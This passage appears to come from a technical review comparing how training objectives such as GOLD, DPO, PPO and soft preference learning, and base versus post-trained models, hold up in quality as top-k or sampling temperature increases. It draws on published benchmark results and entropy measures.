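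Two details of GOLD limit the effect. The first is the floor u, which with u = 0.1 in the example keeps the weight of "authored" from falling below 0.1 however improbable the word becomes, so the process settles at 93% to 7%. The second is the power to which GOLD raises the model's probability to get the weight. Verine and colleagues use the square root, and under the same idealised assumptions their version stops at the equivalent of temperature 0.5. Real training also stops well before its optimum, and one set of parameters is shared across all contexts. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't tell us its size in the models that Pang and He trained.

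### The decoding results

The decoding comparison covers two tasks, question generation and summarisation. In question generation, the model takes a passage with a short span marked as the answer and writes a question with that answer. The model is NQG++, a recurrent network from 2017, and the data come from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. In summarisation, a 2017 pointer-generator network, which can copy words from its input, summarises CNN and Daily Mail news articles in a few sentences. The table gives average scores from three runs (BLEU for questions and ROUGE-2 for summaries) and the retention figures calculated from them.

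| Task and training | Greedy | k = 5 | k = 20 | Retention at k = 5 | Retention at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, maximum likelihood | 14.13 | 11.27 | 10.08 | 80% | 71% |
| Questions, GOLD-s | 16.06 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 96% | 96% |
| Summaries, maximum likelihood | 17.40 | 13.06 | 11.23 | 75% | 65% |
| Summaries, GOLD-s | 18.51 | 17.02 | 16.57 | 92% | 90% |

GOLD does better on every measure. On questions, its score at k = 20 is even higher than the maximum likelihood model's greedy score.

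By k = 5, the maximum likelihood models have already lost about 70% of what they lose by k = 20 on both tasks. GOLD-s has lost 96% of its much smaller total on questions and 77% on summaries. So most of the harm comes from drawing at random among the top five candidates, and less comes from adding the tokens ranked 6 to 20. The experiment did not test k above 20, so it provides no evidence about the tail of the distribution.

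Because the experiment sampled at only two values of k, the shape of the curve between greedy decoding and k = 5 is also unknown. Scores at k = 2 and k = 3 would have shown whether allowing the second choice alone causes most of the drop. Three runs are enough to trust a gap of five points between the training methods, but not the difference of 0.03 between GOLD's scores on questions at k = 5 and k = 20. The scores come from development sets, which researchers normally use to choose settings and stopping points, so they may be slightly inflated, but that would hardly explain such a large difference in slope.

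The scoring is a more serious problem because BLEU heavily penalizes harmless rewording. If a model reproduces a ten-word reference question but replaces the fifth word with a synonym, the output matches nine of the ten single words, seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and three of the seven four-word sequences. BLEU combines these shares in a geometric mean, so the score drops from 100 to about 66, the same as if the new word were nonsense. A more concentrated model avoids some of this penalty simply because its output varies less.

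In Pang and He's human evaluations, crowdworkers preferred GOLD's outputs on question generation and two summarisation tasks. But those outputs came from versions of BART, a pretrained Transformer, so the judgements don't show how readers would rate the sampled text used for the table. The two networks in the table are small by current standards and had no comparable pretraining. A large pretrained model that is already more confident at most steps would lose less quality from a larger k, so GOLD would have a smaller drop to remove.

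### What the GOLD models lost

On question generation, GOLD-s raised held-out perplexity from 29.25 to 158.45. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it measures how improbable the human reference is under the model. The typical probability of a reference token (the geometric mean) fell from about 3.4% to 0.6%, even though GOLD's questions overlap more with the references.

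The distribution of token losses helps explain this. Pang and He's histograms for both tasks show that losses on the reference tokens were spread out under maximum likelihood but concentrated near zero under GOLD. When losses are concentrated near zero, the average can be high only if some are very large. For example, if half the reference tokens had a loss of 0.1 (a probability of about 90%), the other half would need an average loss of about 10 (a probability of roughly one in 20,000) to produce a perplexity of 158. GOLD models are confident and often right, but they gave almost no probability to the human writer's choice when it differed from their own.

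Pang and He intend this tradeoff, because the usual metrics reward precision more than recall. According to the ICLR Blog Track, GOLD can write different texts for different inputs but may be unable to write several good texts for the same input, which is the kind of variety that a larger k should bring out.

How much this costs depends on the task, as a later retest of GOLD-δ shows. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023), which proposes a competing objective, GOLD-δ did slightly better than maximum likelihood on German–English translation, with BLEU of 34.68 against 34.27. It also scored slightly higher on one-sentence news summaries. Those comparisons used beam search. On stories, with BART-base models and top-p sampling at p = 0.95, the results were very different:

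| Measure on stories | Maximum likelihood | GOLD-δ |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct four-word sequences (higher is more varied) | 84.28 | 46.98 |
| Repetition of recent words (lower is better) | 10.31 | 28.23 |
| MAUVE (higher is closer to human text) | 56.42 | 15.44 |

Sampling at p = 0.95 normally produces varied text, so the repetition suggests that GOLD-δ had left few alternatives to sample. A flat BLEU or ROUGE curve would not have revealed this problem, because neither metric rewards variety. The comparison doesn't transfer directly to GOLD-s, which uses a different return, but both use the weight that concentrates probability.

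### Whether a lower temperature would do the same

The decoding comparison does not include a maximum likelihood model sampled at a lower temperature, the control needed to test the sharpening objection. The scores still put some limits on what such a control could show.

Under greedy decoding, GOLD-s beats maximum likelihood by 1.93 points on questions and 1.11 on summaries. Temperature can't change a greedy output, so GOLD-s must rank some tokens differently. At k = 20 the gaps are 5.30 and 5.34 points, so roughly a third of the advantage on questions and a fifth on summaries exists without sampling. The rest appears only under sampling, and concentration could account for all of it.

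As the temperature approaches zero, a maximum likelihood model approaches its own greedy score at every k. At a low enough temperature, the baseline could therefore match GOLD's retention on both tasks, so neither retention figure is evidence of anything beyond concentration. GOLD should still keep its lead on questions, where the baseline would be expected to score no more than about 14.13, below GOLD's 15.38 at k = 20. It might lose its lead on sampled summaries, where the baseline could approach 17.40 and overtake GOLD's 16.57.

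The idealised calculation above never changes the order of the tokens, so it can't explain the better greedy scores. One possible reason is the return in GOLD-s, which is higher for a token whose continuation is predictable under the scoring model, and so can promote a token that was ranked second. Another is that a model with limited capacity may fit predictable text better when tokens it can't predict have less influence on training. In ordinary training, a reference with an odd phrase or an error affects the same parameters as every other text, and GOLD reduces that effect. ICLR Blog Track reports that GOLD-δ did worse than the two versions with returns from the scoring model, which suggests that the return helps. The experiment doesn't show how much of the greedy gain comes from each cause.

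Verine and colleagues provide the nearest thing to the missing control. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on writing stories. To measure precision and recall, they turned 2,000 generated stories and a set of human ones into numerical vectors and counted how many of each fell close to the other set. These are the results with every model at temperature 1:

| Training and decoding | Precision | Recall |
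|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, pure sampling | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| GOLD with square-root weights, pure sampling | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, top-p with p = 0.8 | 88.6% | 3.3% |
| Maximum likelihood, top-p with p = 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Truncating the ordinary model's distribution at p = 0.5 gave almost the same results as retraining it with GOLD. This supports the concentration reading, though both measures are too close to their limits to show any smaller difference between the models. The control also truncates the distribution instead of lowering the temperature, and the task is story generation, where GOLD helps least. The experiment doesn't rule out that GOLD improves the ranking of tokens in translation or question generation.

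AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, offers a rough estimate of how concentrated GOLD makes a model. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the team chose a variant of GOLD because a contest problem has many valid solutions and the system needs to find only one. With and without GOLD, the team divided the logits by 0.2 during training and then tuned the sampling temperature on validation problems. The best temperature was 0.12 without GOLD and 0.25 with it. Relative to the training temperature, the ordinary model worked best when sharpened, at a ratio of 0.6, and the GOLD model when slightly flattened, at 1.25, as we would expect if the GOLD model were already concentrated. The evidence is weak because AlphaCode samples a very large number of programs per problem, and so benefits from some variety, and because a wide range of temperatures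 gave similar results.

A check on held-out text would take less compute because it needs no sampling. If GOLD had only sharpened the maximum likelihood model, dividing GOLD's logits by a suitable temperature above 1 would bring its perplexity on questions back down from 158.45 to 29.25. The greedy scores already show that the match can't be exact, but the remaining difference would indicate how much else the training changed. Even if temperature fully explained the probabilities on reference texts, we still wouldn't know how each model continues after a bad draw of its own. Pang and He also compared human ratings of shorter and longer outputs to look for errors that build up during generation, and a later section discusses that evidence.

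## Other training objectives tested under more random decoding

Few published experiments besides Pang and He's work on GOLD change the training objective and then vary k. Most comparisons of objectives instead vary the temperature, with the whole vocabulary available. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, the same as k = 1, and temperature 1 is pure sampling, the same as k equal to the vocabulary size. Results at those two temperatures are therefore also points on a curve of quality against k.

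Results at temperatures between 0 and 1 are only roughly comparable to top-k results, because lowering the temperature shifts probability toward higher-ranked tokens, while lowering k removes some tokens and leaves the rest in proportion. Temperatures above 1 have no equivalent on the top-k curve, because sampling at those temperatures chooses unlikely tokens more often than the model's own probabilities would. None of the experiments below matched the models on greedy score or entropy before comparing them.

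### Relatives of GOLD

Verine and colleagues compared GOLD with other objectives that, like it, differ from maximum likelihood only in how they weight the reference tokens. One is TaiLr, which aims to reduce the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If Q is the model's probability for the reference token, TaiLr's weight is

$$\frac{Q}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,Q}.$$

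Every weight is 1 when γ = 0, as in maximum likelihood, and Q when γ = 1, as in GOLD-δ without its floor. Verine and colleagues used γ = 0.00001 on stories, so a token with probability 0.001 keeps 99% of its weight, and only tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability lose much. Mixed cross-entropy training, another objective from 2023, uses the weight η + (1 − η)Q, which never falls below η.

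Verine and colleagues also designed objectives that favour recall. Their c-Div loss weights each token by Q to the power 1 − α. Setting α = 0.5 gives the square-root version of GOLD, while α above 1 gives improbable tokens more weight than probable ones. Their λ-PR loss starts from TaiLr's weights but leaves out tokens that the model already considers probable enough. The table shows their results for OLMo-1B fine-tuned on stories, using pure sampling at temperature 1, which is equivalent to top-k sampling with k equal to the vocabulary size. The scores come from the same automatic comparison of generated and human stories as before.

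| Objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| TaiLr | 83.9% | 9.3% |
| λ-PR, λ = 0.1 | 81.3% | 12.6% |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2% | 11.9% |

TaiLr improves both measures slightly, so an objective can discount the most surprising tokens without concentrating the model as GOLD does. The c-Div model would look the most fragile of the four in a test that widened k at temperature 1, but its weights work in the opposite direction to GOLD's. Under the idealised assumptions used earlier for GOLD, training with α = 1.4 produces a model that matches the reference frequencies flattened by a temperature of 1.4, and a lower sampling temperature would undo that flattening.

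Verine and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.8 on stories and found that the recall-oriented models, once tuned, could reach higher recall than maximum likelihood at the same precision. The evidence is weaker for MathQA-Python, a set of mathematics problems that the model answers with short programs. Precision here is pass@1, and recall is the additional share of problems solved within 100 attempts. OLMo-1B trained with maximum likelihood scored 20% precision and 47% recall at temperature 1.6, where its recall was highest. The c-Div model scored 21% and 50% at temperature 1. However, the paper elsewhere lists 30.1% and 46.1% for what appears to be the same c-Div setting, a discrepancy larger than c-Div's gain over maximum likelihood.

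In the same experiments, Verine and colleagues used a strong Llama model to count the tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability at the widest step of each text. The count averaged 0.03% of the vocabulary on programming-contest problems, or roughly 40 tokens out of 128,000, and 3.86% on stories, or about 5,000 tokens. A sweep up to k = 100 therefore covers most of the randomness in contest programs but leaves out much of it at the widest steps of a story. A temperature sweep on stories tests the model on many tokens that the usual values of k exclude.

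### Inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum likelihood judges each token separately. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the reference texts would be the best behaviour, and so takes account of what each token leads to. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches for fine-tuning. Their main method, IQLearn, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on each reference token:

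$$-\log \pi(y_t\mid s_t) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(v(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t) - \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

Here γ is again a discount factor, and v is the estimated value of the text so far, which the method computes as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Adding a constant to all the logits at one step doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves that constant undetermined. IQLearn uses it to carry information about later text. The first two terms in the brackets add up to the logit of the reference token, so the penalty ties that logit to the value of the next position. With λ = 0, the method is maximum likelihood. Like GOLD, IQLearn can learn from reference texts alone.

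The temperature sweep tested a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K (scored by accuracy), summarization of Reddit posts (ROUGE) and English–German translation (BLEU). IQLearn did better than maximum likelihood on all three tasks, mainly at low temperatures. At settings where scores were lower, maximum likelihood was sometimes as good or better. IQLearn also did better on translation without sampling. With beam search, maximum likelihood had a test BLEU of 32.34, while IQLearn trained on reference texts alone scored between 33.69 and 35.68 over seven values of λ.

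This is the opposite of the GOLD result, in which the lead over maximum likelihood grew as k increased. A method whose lead is greatest at low temperature would score higher than maximum likelihood at small k, but its score could then fall faster as k increases, giving it lower retention.

IQLearn also produced more varied outputs than maximum likelihood across three sizes of the language model T5, from about 250 million to 3 billion parameters. As a control, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained maximum likelihood models with a bonus for entropy at each token. The bonus sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the large model's one-sentence news summaries. So IQLearn does not seem to get its variety simply by flattening the distribution at every step. However, the control does not compare models at equal entropy under increasing noise.

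### DPO and PPO

Preference training starts from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual procedure, a reward model learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning on the language model's own samples, with PPO as the algorithm and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling, and adjusts the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. In theory, both methods have the same optimum:

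$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. If they respond differently to temperature, the cause must therefore lie in how they approach the optimum, or in errors along the way.

The experiments that introduced DPO in 2023 compared it with PPO at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won about 57%, its best result. PPO's win rate fell to about that of the base GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO's changed much less. Temperatures 0 and 1 correspond to k = 1 and the full vocabulary, so the results suggest that DPO would also lose less than PPO between those two values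 of k. They don't show whether the loss would come at k = 5 or at a much larger k.

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern on the same task with Pythia-1B. They compared methods in pairs at temperatures 1, 0.75 and 0.25, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As the temperature fell, DPO did better and PPO did worse. They tentatively attribute this to PPO's training at temperature 1.

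The earlier experiment used a fixed opponent, so it showed how each method's own quality changed. The later one compared the methods directly with each other, so PPO's summaries could have improved at low temperature and still lost to DPO's more often because DPO's improved more. Even so, the two results conflict, because DPO's advantage over PPO was largest at high temperature in the first experiment and at low temperature in the second.

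The judge may also have contributed to PPO's result at low temperature. Xu and colleagues told it to prefer the shorter of two clear summaries, and in one of their published examples PPO copies three sentences almost word for word from the post. If PPO copied more at low temperature, it would lose for a reason that has little to do with noise. In a second task, dialogue with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures, with DPO ahead of PPO.

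*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) introduces a variant of DPO whose training target depends on how much better people rated the preferred summary. The variant had a higher win rate against human-written summaries than ordinary DPO across sampling temperatures. This favours the variant at each temperature, but doesn't show that its win rate falls more slowly as temperature rises.

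### Training on samples fits a model to one level of noise

Xu and colleagues' suggested explanation for PPO rests on the general point that a model trained on its own samples learns which choices work well under the randomness used in training. Those choices may not be the best ones when decoding is more or less random.

Suppose a summary can begin in two ways. A precise opening earns a reward of 1 if the next word is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model picks the right word with probability 0.8. A looser opening earns 0.9 whatever comes next. At temperature 1, the precise opening earns 0.8 on average, so training on samples favours the looser one. At temperature 0.25, if only one wrong word is possible, the chance of an error drops to 0.4% and the precise opening becomes the better choice. A model that learned the looser opening at temperature 1 will still use it at 0.25.

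This model's curve is flat because it has learned to write so that a bad draw does less harm, which is real tolerance of noise. Training can also raise the reward by increasing the probability of the right word from 0.8 to nearly 1, which makes the precise opening better at every temperature up to 1. This flattens the curve too, but by concentrating probability on the right word. The KL penalty limits both changes, and they cannot be told apart from the scores alone.

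Training objectives that use the model's own samples usually draw them by pure sampling at temperature 1, which is the right-hand end of the top-k curve. Widening k therefore brings the test closer to the training condition, and greedy decoding is furthest from it. A maximum likelihood model has no such advantage at large k, because its training never samples tokens from the model. If the training software truncates the samples, a different test setting matches training best, so a fair comparison should report the sampling rules used in both training and testing.

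The GANs described earlier are an extreme case. Wulfmeier and colleagues, citing Caccia and colleagues, describe them as working only at temperature 1. In their own experiments, Wulfmeier and colleagues also added T5's own samples to its IQLearn training, which made its outputs more varied but hardly changed its accuracy on GSM8K. They suggest that a model can learn less from its mistakes in text than in control tasks, because it can't return to exactly the same state after a wrong token.

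Verine and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters before and after RLEF, a form of reinforcement learning that uses feedback from running the model's programs. They used 165 programming-contest problems and temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Only the 8-billion-parameter model after RLEF had a pass@1 that did not change with temperature. The larger model's pass@1 still depended on temperature after RLEF, so reinforcement learning does not always remove this dependence. RLEF also raised pass@1 but reduced the additional share of problems solved with 100 attempts rather than one. This loss of variety fits a concentration of probability on fewer programs better than a general ability to cope with noise.

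DRPO, the method Xu and colleagues propose, trains on the recorded preference pairs plus two or three new responses per prompt, sampled from the model during training. It beat both DPO and PPO on summaries at all three temperatures, so sampling during training doesn't by itself make a model do badly at low temperature. PPO's losses there may come from its reward model. In the dialogue task, Xu and colleagues saw PPO exploit an overconfident reward model by repeating high-reward tokens.

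### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

DPO's relative stability in the 2023 experiments may come from concentrating probability on a few responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the optimum shared by DPO and PPO can be extreme. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and 80% of raters prefer the first, then with β = 0.1, a typical value, the optimal model produces the first response 99.9999% of the time, because it raises the raters' four-to-one odds to the tenth power.

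The KL penalty combines two things: a reward for entropy, which favours variety, and a cost for outputs that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where H(π) is the entropy of the model and H(π, π_ref) its cross-entropy with the reference. Setting α = β restores the usual objective. At the optimum, a larger α has the same effect as sampling complete texts from the DPO model at temperature α/β. In the example with two responses, the first one's share falls to 99.9% at α/β = 2, 97% at 4, and 78% at 11, the highest setting they trained. As explained earlier, changing the temperature of complete texts is different from changing it at each token.

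In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled the DPO model at increasing token temperatures and compared it with SPL models trained at different values of α/β. They measured quality by win rate against GPT-4 outputs on 500 queries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge; by the score from a separate reward model; and by the probability of the outputs under the reference model. They also used three measures of variety. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with plain temperature on all nine pairings of these measures.

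They also tried DPO with three truncation rules, including min-p, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. SPL beat all the sampling rules on six of the nine pairings. Each sweep of the DPO model stopped where higher temperatures produced almost nothing but nonsense:

| Sampling rule for the DPO model | Highest temperature tested |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 1.5 |
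| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, k = 180 | 2.5 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 4 |

The top-k row is closest to the test in question, though it varies temperature with k fixed. Keeping only 180 candidates raised the highest usable temperature from 1.5 to 2.5, so much of the damage under plain high-temperature sampling must come from tokens ranked below 180. Min-p raised it further, probably because it can drop all but one or two candidates when the model is confident, while top-k keeps 180 at every step. These results provide little evidence about widening k at temperature 1, where tokens ranked below 180 have far less probability.

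SPL's advantage also does not show that it tolerates more decoding noise, because its extra variety came from training, while DPO's came from the sampler. Testing tolerance would require sampling both models at the same series of k values. The nine pairings instead compare quality at equal diversity, which a later section discusses.

A second experiment measured how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. It started from another Mistral-7B model and used 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary DPO at temperature 1 was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL beat it by 10% at 128 attempts and beat DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. DPO at token temperature 1.2 did poorly in nearly every comparison, while SPL with α/β = 1.2 did fairly well throughout. A modest increase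 in token-level noise therefore hurt DPO on multi-step reasoning, despite any stability it had shown on short summaries between temperatures 0 and 1.

Slocum and colleagues also checked calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its chance of being right. The DPO-trained model was more overconfident than the model it started from. SPL models with higher α/β were better calibrated and about as accurate.

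Better calibration can make a k curve steeper. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly under greedy decoding. With all four options in the candidate set, an overconfident model that always gives its top answer 99% probability still scores about 60%. A calibrated model that gives its top answer 60% and divides the rest equally scores 41%. The first model retains 99% of its greedy accuracy and the second only 69%, even though the second model's probabilities are more accurate.

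## Comparisons of released base and post-trained models

Developers often release a model in two versions. The base model has only been pretrained, while the post-trained model has also gone through instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers), preference training or reinforcement learning. Comparing the two under more random decoding requires no training and tests models that people use. Post-trained models usually lose less quality than their base versions, but some still lose a great deal.

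These comparisons can't show which part of post-training causes the difference, since the objective, the training data and the style of the answers all change together. The prompts usually change too, because a base model needs worked examples to continue from, while a chat model can follow a bare request.

*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) shows how several such differences can occur in one comparison. Grover gave 240 arithmetic problems to three models at temperatures from 0 to 1. The two instruction-tuned models kept roughly the same accuracy throughout, about 12% for Qwen2.5-3B and 30% for Mixtral-8x7B, while the base model, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover attributes the contrast to instruction tuning. But the fall amounts to about five problems, and the models come from different families and differ greatly in size. Two of them also ran with weights rounded to 4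 bits, and the experiment included no base version of either instruction-tuned model.

### Llama 2 and its chat version

Shi and colleagues ran a more informative comparison between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each task, they report only the best score among the five values of k they tested and the k that produced it. The table gives pass@1 for the programming problems of HumanEval and MBPP, accuracy for GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, and ROUGE-L for the one-sentence news summaries of XSUM.

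| Task | Base, greedy | Base, best top-k | Retention | Chat, greedy | Chat, best top-k | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.87 | 9.10 (k = 5) | 66% | 24.79 | 24.41 (k = 10) | 98% |
| MBPP | 17.80 | 10.20 (k = 5) | 57% | 17.20 | 16.00 (k = 5) | 93% |
| HumanEval | 12.80 | 8.54 (k = 20) | 67% | 12.80 | 14.02 (k = 5) | 110% |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.90 | 49.47 (k = 5) | 79% | 50.61 | 51.76 (k = 50) | 102% |
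| XSUM | 27.21 | 22.10 (k = 5) | 81% | 16.42 | 16.28 (k = 10) | 99% |

The base model scored best at k = 5, the smallest value tried, on ten of the eleven tasks that have a reference answer or automatic tests. Its retention on those ten tasks is therefore no higher at k = 100 than at k = 5, and may be much lower. The chat model's best k ranged from 5 to 100 with no obvious pattern, as one would expect if its scores barely changed with k and the best k was due to chance. Taking the best of five noisy scores also raises both models' results slightly.

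A sensitivity analysis in the same paper seems to contradict this, but it reports an average that is a poor guide to how steeply accuracy falls as k grows. Shi and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the best score that any decoding rule reached on the dataset, then average over datasets. Using one k everywhere, instead of the best k for each dataset, lowers this average by similar amounts for the two models, from 74.7 to 71.8 for the base model and from 91.8 to 89.4 for the chat model. But if the fixed k was 5 (the paper prints 0.5), the base model lost nothing on ten of its fourteen datasets, and its whole loss must come from HumanEval and three open-ended writing tasks, where a larger k scored better.

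The difference in prompts is a more serious problem. On GSM8K, the base model's prompt included eight worked examples and the chat model's included none. HumanEval allows a cleaner comparison, because neither model was given examples and both scored 12.80 under greedy decoding. With top-k sampling, the base model fell to 8.54 and the chat model rose to 14.02. HumanEval has only 164 problems, though, so scores of 12.80, 8.54 and 14.02 correspond to 21, 14 and 23 solved problems.

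A model's score can stay nearly flat as k increases and still be low. On XSUM, the chat model keeps 99% of its greedy score, but the base model still scores well above the chat model at k = 5. The base model was given one example summary, which probably helped it match the style of the references.

Shi and colleagues attribute the flat curves partly to the chat model's more concentrated token probabilities. Under pure sampling, the average entropy per token on GSM8K was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model, and on news articles it was 2.37 and 0.52. They also suggest that the chat model's more structured answers leave less room for variation.

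The chat model is much more concentrated than the base model, but its answers on GSM8K still vary between draws, despite its flat curve. Shi and colleagues also drew 20 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, which at k = 10 raised the chat model's accuracy from 24.41% to 37.68%. If every draw had repeated the greedy answer, the vote would have scored 24.79%. Sampling therefore missed some problems that greedy decoding solves and solved about as many that greedy decoding misses.

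### Larger models and other families

The same comparison on GSM8K covers larger versions of Llama 2 and several other families:

| Model | Base, greedy | Base, best top-k | Retention | Post-trained, greedy | Post-trained, best top-k | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 28.81 | 18.20 | 63% | 34.57 | 35.41 | 102% |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.39 | 44.20 | 77% | 51.93 | 51.10 | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.45 | 25.09 | 52% | 69.60 | 65.81 | 95% |
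| Mistral-7B | 43.90 | 38.58 | 88% | 43.75 | 43.59 | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 53.22 | 38.67 | 73% | 48.29 | 41.02 | 85% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 11.98 | 8.64 | 72% | 22.14 | 18.04 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 18.95 | 12.89 | 68% | 50.11 | 36.77 | 73% |

The post-trained version has higher retention in every row, by 5 to 43 percentage points. Post-training can do little for the slope, however. DeepSeek-MoE's chat version has only slightly higher retention than its base version, and it loses more points (13 compared with 6).

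Post-training affects retention more than size does in the Llama 2 family. Increasing the base model from 7 to 70 billion parameters raises its retention from 66% to 77%, still far below the smallest chat model's 98%.

Llama-3-8B lost almost half its accuracy, and its best k was 50. It therefore scored no higher than 25.09 at k = 5, so sampling from only five candidates already lowered its score by at least 23 points. Models trained with maximum likelihood showed the same early drop in the GOLD experiment.

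Vicuna-7B is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on supervised examples, without reinforcement learning. Its retention is 90% on GSM8K and 79% on MBPP, compared with 66% and 57% for the base model and 98% and 93% for Meta's chat model. Supervised examples can apparently produce much of the flattening, although Vicuna's training data also differ from Meta's.

### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure concentration with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step:

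$$B(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right).$$

Here x is the prompt, N is the length of the output, and H is the entropy of the whole output given x. A model that chose evenly between two tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 2, and a model with only one possible output would have a factor of 1. If Shi and colleagues measured entropy in nats, their GSM8K figures correspond to branching factors of about 2.9 for the base Llama 2 and 1.3 for its chat version.

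Yang and colleagues estimate entropy from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, because summing over all possible outputs is infeasible. For short outputs, they average the entropy of the model's distribution at each step. For long outputs, they average −log p over the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and converges to the same value as the output gets longer. They sample at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, so the measure leaves out most of the low-probability tail.

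In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. The reduction was largest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as the output grew longer, in both base and post-trained models.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) confirms the direction of the effect, finding that instruction tuning lowered the branching factor in all 12 comparisons of models and tasks. The reductions were generally larger when the calculation covered the top 5,000 tokens instead of the top 100, so instruction tuning also lowers the probability of tokens that a typical top-k test excludes.

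Post-training stages lower the branching factor by different amounts. Yang and colleagues measured OLMo-2 on story writing, using the intermediate versions its developers released. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In another open pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and applying either DPO or PPO afterwards lowered it to 2.17. If DPO and PPO generally concentrate a model's probabilities to the same extent, average concentration can't explain why they responded differently to temperature in the summarisation experiments described earlier.

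Some of the concentration may depend on how an answer begins. Yang and colleagues generated most of a response with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but used a small instruction-tuned model to supply a word wherever the base model's predictions were uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. Base models thus seem able to produce concentrated continuations after a suitable opening. A different prompt may change the base model's concentration as well as its accuracy.

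Concentration is a drawback when the task calls for randomness. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw from a stated distribution and measured the total variation distance between the target and 200 answers. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were further from the target than their base versions, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 on average. The paper also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which was made by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model on trillions more tokens that are not instructions. Its distance was 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.54. This suggests that instruction tuning, rather than further training in general, causes the increase.

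### Whether the branching factor predicts the loss of accuracy

Yang and colleagues also tested decoding on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt and 64 runs per question. They varied temperature and top-p, not k. Their most random setting was pure sampling, which matches the right-hand end of a top-k curve, where k equals the vocabulary size. The losses below are relative to a mild sampling setting, not greedy decoding, and the branching factors come from the same mild setting.

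| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy under pure sampling | Share lost | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% | 1.35 |

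Yang and colleagues conclude that post-trained models typically vary by less than 10% and base models by up to 31%. The figure for post-trained models holds for only two of the three compared here. The third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost 20%, slightly more than the much larger base model.

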